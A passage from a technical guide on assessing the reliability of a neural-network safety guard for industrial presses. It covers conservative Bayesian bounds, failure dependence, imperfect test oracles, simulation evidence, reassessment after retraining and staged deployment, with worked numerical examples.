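An assessor who can exclude extreme dependence also avoids the fall in confidence. Suppose there is good evidence that λ is at most 0.5, so that failures come in runs averaging no more than two entries. Even with 5% doubt about positive dependence, confidence in the guard reaches 95% after about 1,220 entries and keeps rising. The fall returns only if the assessor has to allow λ above about 0.9, where a guard that fails the requirement becomes at least as likely to produce a long clean record as one with a pfd of 0.0001. The fall is therefore an artefact of allowing for extreme dependence, though not knowing how failures cluster does slow the earlier rise in confidence.

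The Klotz model also simplifies the dependence. It uses one λ for the whole period and assumes that each outcome depends only on the previous one. If low sun blinds the camera for one entry every evening, the failures are a day apart and look isolated, even though they follow a predictable pattern. Piazzoni and colleagues fit a similar two-state model to a vehicle's detections, but estimate separate transition probabilities for each combination of an object's position and visibility. A software update can also change the dependence. If the chance of failure varies over time, Salako and Zhao recommend a claim about future failure-free operation instead of one about the pfd.

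### Practical checks

Independence is most plausible when demands are rare and the software and its surroundings return to a fresh state between them. For the press guard, testers can clear any memory of earlier frames before each entry, provided the installed guard does the same. They can also change the worker, clothing and lighting between entries, in proportions that match the operational profile. Shuffling stored frames doesn't make them independent, because 3,000 shuffled frames still come from 150 entries.

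Spacing the samples works if dependence fades with time. In the Klotz model, the correlation between outcomes $m$ demands apart is $((\lambda-x)/(1-x))^m$. With λ = 0.9 and a pfd of 0.001, this correlation falls below 0.01 after 44 entries, or about two days, so the assessor would count only one entry in 44 as evidence of success. The assessor should fix the spacing before the test and still investigate every miss, including those on entries that don't count. Spacing doesn't remove dependence that recurs, such as when the same worker returns each Monday in the same gloves.

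The assessor should put failures that might share a cause in the same group. This may mean counting workers instead of entries if gloves are the main concern, or counting presses or days if window glare is. Larger groups leave fewer independent units, so the assessor should use knowledge of the site to choose the groups before seeing which choice produces a pass.

Finally, the assessor can repeat the calculation with different values of $\phi_2$ and different upper limits on λ. For the press guard, the assessor cannot reach 95% confidence if $\phi_2$ is above about 3% and λ has no upper limit below 1. If the decision changes across the values the assessor considers reasonable, evidence about what the entries have in common will be more useful than another thousand entries by the same people.

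## Check that the data represent operation and that failures are recorded

Even when every entry into the press is independent, a record with no failures can make the guard look more reliable than it is. The tests may include too few of the demands on which the guard fails, or the guard may fail without anyone recording it.

### When a rare condition carries most of the risk

Suppose 2% of entries in use happen under glare from a window. The guard misses 1 in 20 of these and 1 in 10,000 of the rest, so its pfd is about 0.0011, slightly above the bound of 0.001. Testers run 10,000 entries, mostly at times of day when there is no glare. A typical result would be:

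| Condition | Share in use | Entries tested | Misses | Miss rate | Share × miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light | 0.98 | 9,960 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Glare | 0.02 | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.0010 |
| Total | 1 | 10,000 | 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |

The overall miss rate of 0.0003 makes the guard look more than three times better than the bound. Multiplying each condition's miss rate by its share in use gives the right answer, but much less precisely. The standard error rises from 0.0002 to 0.0007 because the result depends mainly on the 40 entries under glare. With two misses in those 40, the miss rate under glare could plausibly be anything from 0.6% to 17%, which puts the pfd between about 0.0002 and 0.0035.

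If the testers had matched the proportions in use, they would have run 200 entries under glare, and the standard error would have been 0.0003. With 2,000 entries under glare and 8,000 in ordinary light, it would have been about 0.00015. Testing a rare condition more often than it occurs in use is therefore useful, provided the assessor reweights the results.

Reweighting requires an accurate figure for each condition's share of entries, which can come from an operating log, as in the cell-based estimate of the pfd. If glare actually affects 4% of entries, the pfd is 0.0021 instead of 0.0011. The tested entries must also be typical of their condition, because reweighting cannot correct for 40 entries that all took place beside one window on one afternoon.

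### A bound for a clean record

If the guard misses nobody during the test, the reweighted estimate is zero whatever the weights. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derived an upper bound for this case. With classical confidence $c$,

$$\text{pfd} \leq \max_i\left(\frac{w_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{1-c}$$

where $w_i$ is the share of class $i$ in use and $n_i$ is the number of tests in that class. For 95% confidence the logarithm is about 3.

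To derive it, let $\lambda_i$ be the unknown failure probability in class $i$. The chance of passing every test is at most $e^{-\sum n_i\lambda_i}$. If the assessor considers only values of $\lambda_i$ that give at least a 5% chance of passing, $\sum n_i\lambda_i$ can't exceed 3. Within that limit, the pfd is highest when all the failures are in the class with the fewest tests relative to its share in use.

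For 10,000 entries without a miss, 40 of them under glare, the bound is $0.02/40 \times 3 = 0.0015$. An assessor who ignored the two conditions would claim 0.0003. Another 20 successes under glare would lower the correct bound to 0.001.

The bound assumes that the classes don't overlap, the assessor knows their shares, tests are independent and the testers notice every failure. It is unnecessarily pessimistic if the worst class has fewer than three tests, or fewer than five for 99% confidence.

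In one example, Bishop and Povyakalo divide 3,000 successful tests among five classes, with six tests in the rarest. If demands in use fall into the classes in the same proportions, the 95% bound is 0.001. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of demands instead of 0.2%, the bound rises to 0.051. For that same change, an exact calculation gives 0.040, while an earlier formula by Ehrenberger gives only 0.002. Adding 300 tests to each class would keep the bound at 0.001 even if any class's share rose by ten percentage points.

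The same mismatch affects a conservative Bayesian assessment. With 90% prior confidence that the guard's pfd is at most 0.0001, 10,000 successes appear to give over 99.99% confidence in the bound of 0.001. If the assessor treats glare and ordinary light separately, the worst-case confidence is only 96.2%. Under the worst-case prior, a bad guard fails in glare, where only 40 entries could reveal its failures, while a good guard fails in ordinary light, where 9,960 entries would probably have revealed at least one.

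### When failures go unrecorded

A test oracle is the procedure that judges whether each output was right. Judging is fairly easy for a nuclear protection system because, as Bishop and Povyakalo explain, every simulated incident should shut the reactor down. A press guard's oracle might be a second sensor or a person watching video. Reliability calculations usually assume that the oracle detects every failure. *The effect of imperfect error detection on reliability assessment via life testing* (Ammann, Brilliant and Knight, 1994) examines what happens when it doesn't.

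Suppose the oracle detects 80% of the guard's misses. The chance of recording no failures is then $(1-0.8\,\text{pfd})^n$ instead of $(1-\text{pfd})^n$, and it takes about 25% more entries to support the bound of 0.001 with 95% confidence.

| Method | Perfect oracle | Oracle that detects 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 2,995 | 3,744 |
| CBI, θ = 0.9 and ε = 0.0001 | 830 | 1,038 |

The correction is small because the assessor knows the detection rate and it is the same for every miss. An assessor who wrongly trusted the oracle could make a much larger error. A miss on entry 831 should reduce the worst-case confidence from 95% to 2%, but the oracle has a one in five chance of failing to detect it, which would leave the reported confidence at 95%.

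The oracle may also overlook exactly the cases that the guard gets wrong. If reviewers use software trained on similar images, it may make the same mistakes as the guard on grey gloves. Suppose there is a 1% prior probability that the guard breaks the requirement in a way the oracle never detects. Further successes can't rule this out, so the worst-case confidence peaks at about 98% and then falls, as it does with a 1% doubt about positive dependence.

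Testers can check the oracle by giving it recordings of known misses. If the oracle finds 80 out of 100, they can be 95% confident that it detects at least 72% of misses, and at that rate the classical test needs about 4,160 entries. The recordings should include the difficult cases, or the estimated detection rate will be too high. A light curtain is a useful oracle because it doesn't rely on images. If something interrupts the curtain and the network hasn't reacted, the log can record a possible miss.

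A British defence manual published by the Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS) warns that when people report failures in service manually, they under-report and misdiagnose them, especially transient ones. Oracles also raise false alarms, and one that wrongly reported a miss on 1 in 1,000 correct responses would make a perfect guard appear to have a pfd of 0.001. Reviewers should therefore check every reported miss and a random sample of apparent successes.

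### When the log omits the type of failure

A log that counts every failure correctly can still be misleading if it omits the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad's August 2026 study gives the example of a monitor that can override a self-driving car's plan. In an illustrative log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor makes two false alarms and two misses. Each log entry contains the software version, the inputs and the driving conditions. An American trial of connected vehicles set a precedent for such detailed logging by recording data ten times a second, alongside video for analysts to review.

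Let $P$ and $Q$ be the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss, and let $k_1$ and $k_2$ be the numbers observed. The likelihoods with and without the type of failure are

$$L_{\text{typed}} = P^{k_1}Q^{k_2}(1-P-Q)^{n-k_1-k_2}$$

$$L_{\text{untyped}} = (P+Q)^{k}(1-P-Q)^{n-k}$$

The assessor starts with 90% confidence that $P+Q$ is at most $1.09 \times 10^{-10}$ and wants 95% confidence in a weaker bound. The assessor also assumes a minimum, either for the total error probability or for the probability of each error type. In the numerical examples, each type has a probability of at least $10^{-15}$.

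The two likelihoods are identical until the monitor makes an error. The table shows what happens if it makes one just after reaching 95% confidence.

| Does the log record the type? | Floor applies to | Further successes needed to regain 95% |
|---|---|---|
| No | Total or each type | Levels off at about 9.2 billion for very long records |
| Yes | Each type | About $10^{13}$ if the error follows $9 \times 10^{11}$ successes, and more for longer records |
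| Yes | Total only | No number is enough |

The last case cannot work because a lower bound on the total still allows good monitors that raise false alarms but never miss anything, and a single observed miss rules out all of them.

The difference is much smaller for shorter records. Suppose the press guard's bound of 0.001 covered both false alarms and misses, with a floor of one in two million for each. After one error, the assessor would need about 9,270 entries in total if the error's type was recorded and 7,660 if it was not. The thousandfold difference in the table comes from extremely strict targets and very long records.

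Salako and Muhammad show that if the error types are missing, the assessor can stay conservative by calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and taking the lowest. For example, two errors could be two false alarms, two misses or one of each.

The study assumes that the assessor counts and labels failures correctly, so it doesn't address an oracle that detects only 80% of them. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that their model doesn't account for uncertain counts or wrong labels.

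### When simulated demands count

Engineers have long tested conventional systems with simulated demands. The Sizewell B protection software handled 5,000 of them to support a claimed pfd of 0.001. Its inputs were measurements such as temperature and pressure, which are much easier to simulate than everything in a camera image that might affect a neural network.

Simulated evidence is tempting to count because there is so much of it. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020 that Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million on public roads. If simulated miles counted the same as road miles, the simulated distance would be 36 times what a classical test requires to show that a car matches human drivers.

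Before counting simulated successes as operational evidence, an assessor needs to show that the simulated demands follow the operational profile and that the system would fail in simulation wherever it would fail in reality. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. They distinguish false confidence, when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, from false alarms, when it fails in simulation but passes in reality. They recommend running the same scenarios in simulation and in reality and reporting how often each kind of disagreement occurs. Neither more realistic images nor agreement between two simulators proves that simulated test results match real ones. Repeating a simulation reduces random variation but doesn't correct errors in the simulator.

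For the press guard, engineers could reconstruct real entries in the simulator. If the simulator reproduces 80% of real misses, its successes need the same correction as those from an oracle that detects 80%. The engineers would need real misses to estimate that percentage. Even if the simulator reproduces 20 out of 20, they can claim with 95% confidence only that it reproduces at least 86%. They would need about 40,000 real entries to collect 20 misses from a guard with a pfd of 0.0005. Misses from earlier versions would be easier to find, but the current version may fail for different reasons.

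Another approach uses simulation to make a real test more precise. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, pair $n$ real runs with simulations of the same runs and add $m$ further simulations. If ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results, the variance of the estimated average falls to

$$1 - \frac{m}{m+n}\rho^2$$

times its value with real runs alone. They used this method to estimate how close a self-driving car came to other vehicles at intersections. With a correlation of 0.995, 138 real runs and 781 extra simulations were as informative as 807 real runs. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the simulations hardly helped until the researchers trained a model to predict the real results from them.

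This method suits quantities that vary from run to run, such as distance, better than very rare failures. If the guard misses nobody in the real test, the assessor can't estimate a correlation because every real result is the same. Luo and colleagues note that their analysis covers only averages and assumes i.i.d. samples.

The safest use of simulation is to prepare for real tests. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) bases its safety guarantee entirely on tests in the real environment, so a poor simulator requires more tests but doesn't weaken the guarantee. In a conservative Bayesian assessment, simulated successes can similarly help justify the prior confidence θ, but only real demands count towards $n$.

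The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted an international regulation for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. It requires manufacturers to show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

### What monitoring in service can detect

The UNECE regulation also requires continuous monitoring in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Monitoring works best for changes in conditions that the system can measure. Suppose the share of entries under glare rises from 2% to 6%, which raises the pfd in the first example from 0.0011 to about 0.0031. In 200 entries, or ten days, the expected number under glare rises from 4 to 12. An alarm that sounds at nine glare entries would detect the change about 85% of the time and sound by chance in about 2%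 of ten-day periods without a change. Counting misses would reveal the change much more slowly, because the expected number in 200 entries rises only from 0.2 to 0.6.

Measurements can detect changes that don't affect safety and fail to detect dangerous ones. New gloves that blend into the machine could cause many misses without changing the brightness or contrast of the images. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025) extends AMLAS, an established process for writing safety arguments about machine learning, because AMLAS doesn't sufficiently cover changes such as frost or dimmer light.

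To measure performance directly, the monitor needs correct labels for recent demands. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that these labels often arrive late or not at all, and that the usual substitutes, such as measures of input change, correlate only weakly with the actual loss of performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a method that tries to separate harmful changes from harmless ones using unlabelled data. Its guarantee depends on assumptions about how the data have changed. Labels are easier to get for a press guard with a light curtain, because the curtain can label entries as they happen.

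### Estimating performance by situation

Keeping a separate record for each condition helps an assessor find out where a network is weak. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, do this for situations defined by factors such as weather and time of day. For a situation with $r$ successes and $s$ failures, their standard settings give

$$\text{estimated success probability} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

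$$\text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

If the system is 80% sure that it is raining, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a result to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather. It then combines the situations, weighting each by how often it occurs.

After a simulated trial with known failure rates, Herd and colleagues applied CUBICS to YOLOv12, an object detector, using 10,000 images from the BDD100K driving dataset. These are some of their results for detecting people.

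| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated chance of detection | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall figure does not show the poor performance in fog. Combining the separate estimates also gives 65.3%, but with 21 times the uncertainty. The averages agree because the share of each situation comes from the same images. The assessor would have to take those shares from operation to correct a mismatch between testing and use.

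The detector seems to have a more serious problem in fog than Herd and colleagues describe. They present it as appearing adequate in fog but needing more testing. If the 22 results are independent, however, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate in fog is about 8% to 45%, well below the rate on clear days.

They also tested what happens when the system misidentifies the weather, and concluded that these errors mainly make the situations look more alike, without creating false precision. Their formulas don't support that conclusion for situations with little data. If a tenth of the clear-day results were recorded as fog, the estimate for fog would rise from 25% to 63% and its uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.0045.

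CUBICS is useful for deciding where to test, but its estimates are not worst-case predictions. Its standard settings amount to a uniform prior for each situation. The number of situations also doubles with each yes-or-no condition, so ten conditions produce 1,024 situations, many with hardly any data.

The method gives old and new results equal weight, so it is slow to detect drift. Suppose the press guard has missed 100 of 2,000 entries under glare and its miss rate then doubles to 10%. After 200 more entries, the estimated miss rate would rise only from 5.0% to 5.5%. A separate estimate for the latest 200 entries would reveal the change much sooner. Neither estimate would cover a situation that nobody had defined and that had not yet occurred.

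## Reassess after retraining, an update or a new environment

The press guard that misses 1 in 20 entries under glare has a pfd of about 0.0011. Its developers retrain the network on more images with glare, and it now misses only 1 in 200 of those entries. But it has also started to miss 1 in 25 entries by people in grey gloves, who make 5% of all entries, so its pfd has doubled to about 0.0022.

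Because retraining can change the response to every image, the new version has its own pfd, and the assessor needs to keep the two records apart. If the old version A has handled $n_A$ demands without failure and the new version B has handled $n_B$, the likelihood is

$$(1-\text{pfd}_A)^{n_A}\,(1-\text{pfd}_B)^{n_B}$$

Adding the counts together would treat the two pfds as one.

The safety standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, suggest that this is too strict. Small changes can ruin a system but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though it is hard to decide how much weight to give it.

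### A joint prior for the old and new versions

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, start from a belief that assessors often hold informally, that the new system is no worse than the old one. American regulators of medical devices, for instance, have a simplified approval process for a device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Littlewood and colleagues write the belief as

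$$\Pr(\text{pfd}_B \leq \text{pfd}_A) = \varphi$$

where φ is the assessor's confidence in improvement. The prior is now a joint distribution over pairs of pfds. On a square with the old pfd along the bottom and the new one up the side, φ is the probability of the region on or below the diagonal. The assessor adds whatever they know about the old version, and the calculation finds the worst joint prior that agrees with both statements.

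The table gives the worst-case expected pfd of the new version for φ = 0.9 and three kinds of knowledge about the old one.

| Knowledge of the old version | Before testing the new version | After 1,000 successes | After 10,000 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% sure that its pfd is at most 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.00104 | 0.0010 |
| The same, and 50% sure that it is fault-free | 0.11 | 0.00036 | 0.000037 |
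| A complete distribution with a mean of 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.00067 | 0.00026 |

The values before testing are high because the assessor has a 10% doubt about the improvement, and the worst prior assumes that a worse new version always fails. A few successes rule out that assumption. As with a single version, the expected pfd in the first row cannot fall below 0.001, but this limit disappears if the prior allows for fault-freeness. Littlewood and colleagues print 0.201 for the last row's value before testing, but their formula gives 0.101.

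### Why the old version's distribution is too optimistic

An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one might use the old version's pfd distribution as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this is optimistic once the new version starts passing tests, even though the prior gives the new version no credit for being better.

Suppose the assessor thinks the old guard's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.01. Suppose also that the new guard is certainly no worse than the old one and has handled 1,000 entries without a miss.

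| Result for the new guard | Old guard's odds reused | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the bound of 0.001 | Over 99.99% | 71% |
| Expected pfd | 0.00010 | 0.00038 |

With the old odds, a bad new guard has a pfd of 0.01 and would almost certainly have missed somebody, so the 1,000 successes practically rule it out. But if the old guard was bad, the new one could be better and still not good enough. A new guard with a pfd just above 0.001 is nearly ten times better than a bad old one but fails the requirement, and the improvement makes it harder to detect because it has a 37% chance of passing the test.

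The error can grow with testing. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old version's pfd follows a beta distribution with a mean of 0.001, and the assessor is certain of the improvement.

| Successes by the new version | Expected pfd with the old distribution as prior | Worst-case expected pfd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 0.00047 | 0.00050 |
| 10,000 | 0.000083 | 0.00014 |
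| 100,000 | 0.0000089 | 0.000026 |

The problem doesn't arise if the assessor states only that the old version's pfd has a probability θ of being at most ε. The worst-case prior for confidence in the required bound already places all the doubt just above that bound. Zhao and colleagues show in their vehicle study that an assessor who is certain of the improvement can then add the two records.

### When improvement is likely but not certain

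Certainty is rarely justified. Salako and colleagues describe several situations in which an assessor can expect improvement but must leave room for doubt.

| Change | How it could make matters worse |
|---|---|
| Developers build a replacement by better methods | The old system was an unusually good product of the poorer methods |
| Developers remove known defects | The repair introduces a new fault |
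| Engineers add an independent safety monitor | The addition creates a fault in the design of the whole system |
| A system that passed stress tests goes into ordinary use | The testers were wrong about which demands are difficult |

They suggest basing φ on how often similar changes have done harm. Such a record is hard to compile for neural networks. Developers can run the old and new versions on the same labelled images, but they would need tens of thousands of images to detect a rise in pfd from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

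Suppose the old press guard has handled 830 entries without a miss, which gives 95% confidence that it meets the bound of 0.001 if θ = 0.9 and ε = 0.0001. The table shows how many entries the retrained guard must then handle without a miss to reach the same confidence. The middle column uses Zhao and colleagues' formula, in which θ applies only to the old version. The last column assumes the assessor has the same prior confidence in the new version, which Salako and colleagues allow.

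| Confidence in improvement, φ | θ applies to the old version only | θ applies to both |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 242 | 148 |
| 95% | 912 | 618 |
| 90% | 1,455 | 1,053 |
| 80% | 2,190 | 1,053 |

An assessor who ignored the old guard's record and started with 90% confidence in the new guard would need 830 entries. The old record therefore shortens the test only if φ is above about 93%. Below that, it seems to lengthen the test, which is odd because the record contains no failures.

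This happens because the worst-case prior gives some probability to the case where the old guard fails every time and the new one is good. The old guard's first success rules out that case, which removes some of the support for the new guard. Few assessors believe in this combination, but their stated beliefs allow it. An assessor with evidence against it should add that evidence to the prior beliefs, but Salako and colleagues warn against choosing whichever form of belief gives the most favourable answer.

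A very long old record causes a second problem. The table shows the worst-case confidence in the retrained guard before it has handled any entries, with φ = 0.99 and θ = 0.9 for both versions.

| Old guard's entries without a miss | Confidence that the new guard meets the bound |
|---|---|
| 830 | 94% |
| 5,000 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 97% |
| 50,000 | 37% |

The assessor's 1% doubt about the improvement could all fall on the case where the old guard is perfect and the new one has a pfd just above 0.001. After 50,000 successes, a perfect old guard is far more plausible than one with a pfd of 0.0001, so this case dominates. In Salako and colleagues' own self-driving car example, with φ = 0.95, confidence in the new version rises until the old one has driven 460 million miles without a death, then declines.

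### Improvement however good the old version was

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove both effects with a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must have the same confidence φ in the improvement whatever the old version's pfd turns out to be. Evidence that the old version was superb then can't count against the new one. If φ is greater than θ, the worst-case confidence in the new version approaches

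$$\frac{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^{n_B}}{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^{n_B} + (1-\varphi)(1-p_{req})^{n_B}}$$

as the old record grows. This is the formula for a single version with φ in place of θ. For the press guard, a long old record would in effect raise the prior confidence in the new version from 90% to 99%. With no new entries, the confidence can't exceed φ, however long the old record is. The result is a limit, and Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues had not yet worked out how quickly confidence approaches it.

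The belief in unconditional improvement suits an added safety monitor. If the monitor can only stop the press, the new system fails only on demands where the old one also failed, whether these were many or few. The belief will seldom hold for retraining alone, because the better the old network was, the less confident an assessor should be that its successor is at least as good. A network that misses one entry in a hundred leaves plenty of room for improvement, but one that misses one in a million is easier to make worse than better.

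According to Salako and Muhammad, a 2024 continuation of this work found that combining the old record with prior confidence in fault-freeness can strengthen claims when data on the new version are scarce.

### Moving to a less demanding environment

The same mathematics applies when the network stays the same but its environment changes. The old environment replaces version A, the new one replaces version B, and φ is the confidence that the new environment is no harder. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a self-driving car has covered 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers there. Supporting the same claim in a second city takes no further miles if φ is 1, about 19 million if φ is 0.99 and about 170 million if φ is 0.8.

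The argument that a new environment is easier is clearest when only the proportions of known kinds of demand change. If the original press guard moves to a factory where glare affects 0.5% of entries instead of 2%, its pfd falls from 0.0011 to 0.00035. To expect a fall, the assessor needs to know only that the guard is more likely to miss an entry in glare than in ordinary light, and that neither miss rate changes. Engineers can apply the same reasoning by testing with more glare than the guard will encounter in use. A test without failures then supports a claim about ordinary operation.

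Salako and colleagues distinguish this from a weaker argument, in which testers know only that certain kinds of demand usually cause more failures in products of this type. That knowledge supports a claim about the expected pfds in the two environments, but this particular network could still be an exception.

An environment can also be harder in a way that nobody considered. The new factory might have less glare but issue grey gloves to everybody. Littlewood and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket. Its engineers reused an inertial platform that had worked on Ariane 4, wrongly believing that the new rocket would be no more demanding, and the first Ariane 5 was destroyed. Littlewood and colleagues' warning about priors also applies here, because using the pfd distribution from the old environment is optimistic even if the new one is certainly no harder.

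### Extending use in stages

When earlier versions can't supply enough evidence, the rest must come from operating the new version. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how fast a manufacturer can safely extend that operation. A small trial supports a prediction over a short period. If the system operates safely during that trial, the result supports a larger trial, and so on.

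The calculation uses the worst-case future reliability for a single version, including the factor $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ if the system may not be fault-free. With 90% prior confidence that the system is fault-free and no failures so far, there is at least a 95% chance that it will handle three times as many further demands without a failure.

In one example, presses have both the network and a simple backup monitor, and a mishap occurs when both miss the same entry. The assessor is 90% confident that a mishap happens at most once in ten million entries. Each press has 600 entries a month. In the first month, testers use a dummy arm. Each later stage has three times as many entries as all earlier stages combined.

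| Month | Presses | Earlier entries | Entries this month | Worst-case chance of no mishap this month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, with a dummy arm | 0 | 600 | Nobody at risk |
| 2 | 3 | 600 | 1,800 | 95.1% |
| 3 | 12 | 2,400 | 7,200 | 95.0% |
| 4 | 48 | 9,600 | 28,800 | 94.8% |
| 5 | 48 | 38,400 | 28,800 | 97.6% |

If the factory expanded to 192 presses in month 5, the last figure would be 94.0%. Keeping the number at 48 gives the operating record time to grow relative to the number of presses in use.

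Even if the chance of a mishap is limited to about 5% a month, the chance over the whole programme can be higher. At the end of month 1, the worst-case chance of getting through months 2 to 4 without a mishap is only about 90%. The assessor started with a 10% doubt about the system, and 600 entries with a dummy arm have hardly reduced it.

For a fleet that grows at a steady rate, the record increases with the square of the time elapsed. If the permitted future operation is $k$ times the past operation, the horizon in calendar time is

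$$t_{\text{future}} = \left(\sqrt{k+1}-1\right) t_{\text{past}}$$

With $k=3$, a year without a mishap supports one more year. With $k=5$, five years without a mishap support about 7.2 more, but doubling the production rate at that point cuts this to 5.8 years.

The method assumes that the system and its use don't change. Early use must also resemble later use, and data from three presses in one factory can't represent every glove and window. Bishop and colleagues consider the method suitable for vehicles with limited tasks in controlled places, such as trucks in a mine, and for the first months of a car meant for public roads. Manufacturers update such cars often, and each update again raises the question of whether earlier evidence still applies. Bishop and colleagues leave open how to combine staged deployment with a claim that the system has improved. A single early mishap destroys the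 confidence, which they think is reasonable for a system that should hardly ever have one.

### The risk to early users

One objection to this approach is that the first users are test subjects, whose exposure produces the evidence that protects later users. The risk is also unequal. In the schedule above, the worst-case chance that the next entry ends in a mishap falls from about 1 in 15,000 at the start of month 2 to about 1 in 240,000 at the start of month 4.

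A limit on total mishaps across a fleet can be met while a few people carry most of the risk. Bishop and colleagues don't address this inequality. They discuss a regulator who wants no harm at all, a manufacturer who fears one accident will frighten buyers away, and a company that has to pay compensation, and in all three cases they count mishaps across the fleet. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2023) also presented incremental deployment as a way to contain the risk for the whole fleet.

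One reply is that no method avoids early risk. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) uses the examples of the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima to point out that any assessment made before operation may be wrong. The first passengers on a certified aircraft also face that doubt, but nobody gives them a figure for it. This is a good reason to state the risk openly, but it doesn't justify imposing the risk on people who haven't agreed to it, such as pedestrians near a self-driving car.

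Staging also protects later users only if somebody notices a mishap and stops the system quickly. Suppose the two safeguards together miss one entry in 1,000, and the factory takes a week to recognise the first mishap. The expected number of further mishaps that week is about seven with 48 presses running and 0.4 with three. If the factory could stop every press as soon as the first mishap happened, the number of entries before that mishap would be the same whether it had started with three presses or 48.

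A fairer plan would limit the risk to each person as well as to the fleet. For instance, the factory could require that no worker face more risk per entry than under the old protection. If that protection failed once in 20,000 entries, testers would need about 790 entries with a dummy arm, rather than 600, before the first worker used the press. The factory could also keep the old protection running during the early stages and let workers refuse to take part.

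### Why fewer take-overs do not prove safety

Developers of self-driving cars often have another record that seems to improve with each version. Safety drivers take control when the car fails or seems about to, and these take-overs become rarer. They are much more frequent than serious accidents, so the trend is easy to measure and tempting to extrapolate. Zhao and colleagues extrapolated it with forecasting models fitted to Waymo's take-overs.

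The number of take-overs depends on the driver as well as the car. Some drivers intervene when there is no danger, and both the driver and the car may miss a danger that passes without consequences. Drivers are also likely to pay less attention and trust the car more as it improves. Suppose the figures for 100,000 miles are as follows.

| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations | 10 | 8 |
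| Take-overs in dangerous situations | 9 | 4 |
| Unnecessary take-overs | 40 | 6 |
| All take-overs | 49 | 10 |
| Dangerous situations without a take-over | 1 | 4 |

Take-overs have fallen by 80%, but dangerous situations that nobody dealt with have become four times as common. A company judged by its take-over rate could also lower that rate by telling drivers to intervene less.

Even an accurate count of dangerous situations wouldn't justify extending the trend, because the latest update may have made the car worse. To rely on the trend, developers would need evidence that their way of updating the car makes hazardous failures rarer every time. Zhao and colleagues think restrictions on training might help provide that evidence, but they know of no argument that provides it and suspect that one may be infeasible.

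They see a more modest use for the forecasts, as a source of the prior belief in a conservative Bayesian assessment. The developers would first have to remove unnecessary take-overs from the log and add the dangers that drivers missed. They would also have to show that predictions the model made with 99% confidence had proved right about 99% of the time. Researchers have rarely tested these models at such high confidence.

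## Write the safety argument and review it

A safety case must connect the required bound, the prior, the test record and the assumptions so that a reviewer can see which claim rests on which evidence. Zhao and colleagues do this in their neural-network framework with goal structuring notation (GSN), a type of diagram that Tim Kelly described in a 1999 thesis at the University of York. Its main elements are as follows.

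| Element | Purpose | Example for the press guard |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | States a claim | The pfd is at most 0.001 |
| Strategy | Explains how smaller goals support a larger one | Combine a prior with test results |
| Solution | Points to evidence | The log of 2,000 entries |
| Context | Fixes the setting in which a claim applies | One press line, software version 2.3 |
| Assumption | States what the argument takes for granted | Entries are independent |
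| Away goal | Repeats a claim that another part of the safety case supports | The light curtain works |
| Undeveloped goal | Marks a claim that still lacks support | The guard is fair to all workers |

The diagram starts with one goal at the top and branches down until every branch ends in a solution or an undeveloped goal. The main alternative is claims, arguments and evidence (CAE), which Dong and colleagues use for their underwater robot. The two notations express much the same reasoning.

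### The 2020 argument from top to bottom

The top goal in Zhao and colleagues' framework is that the network is sufficiently safe. The strategy is to show that it has every property that matters for safety in the given application. They give a full argument only for reliability, where the goal is that the pfd is no greater than the required bound, with a stated level of confidence.

Conservative Bayesian inference is the strategy for that goal. To support it, the assessor has to justify the partial prior, supply the operational data, and show that the statistical model's assumptions hold.

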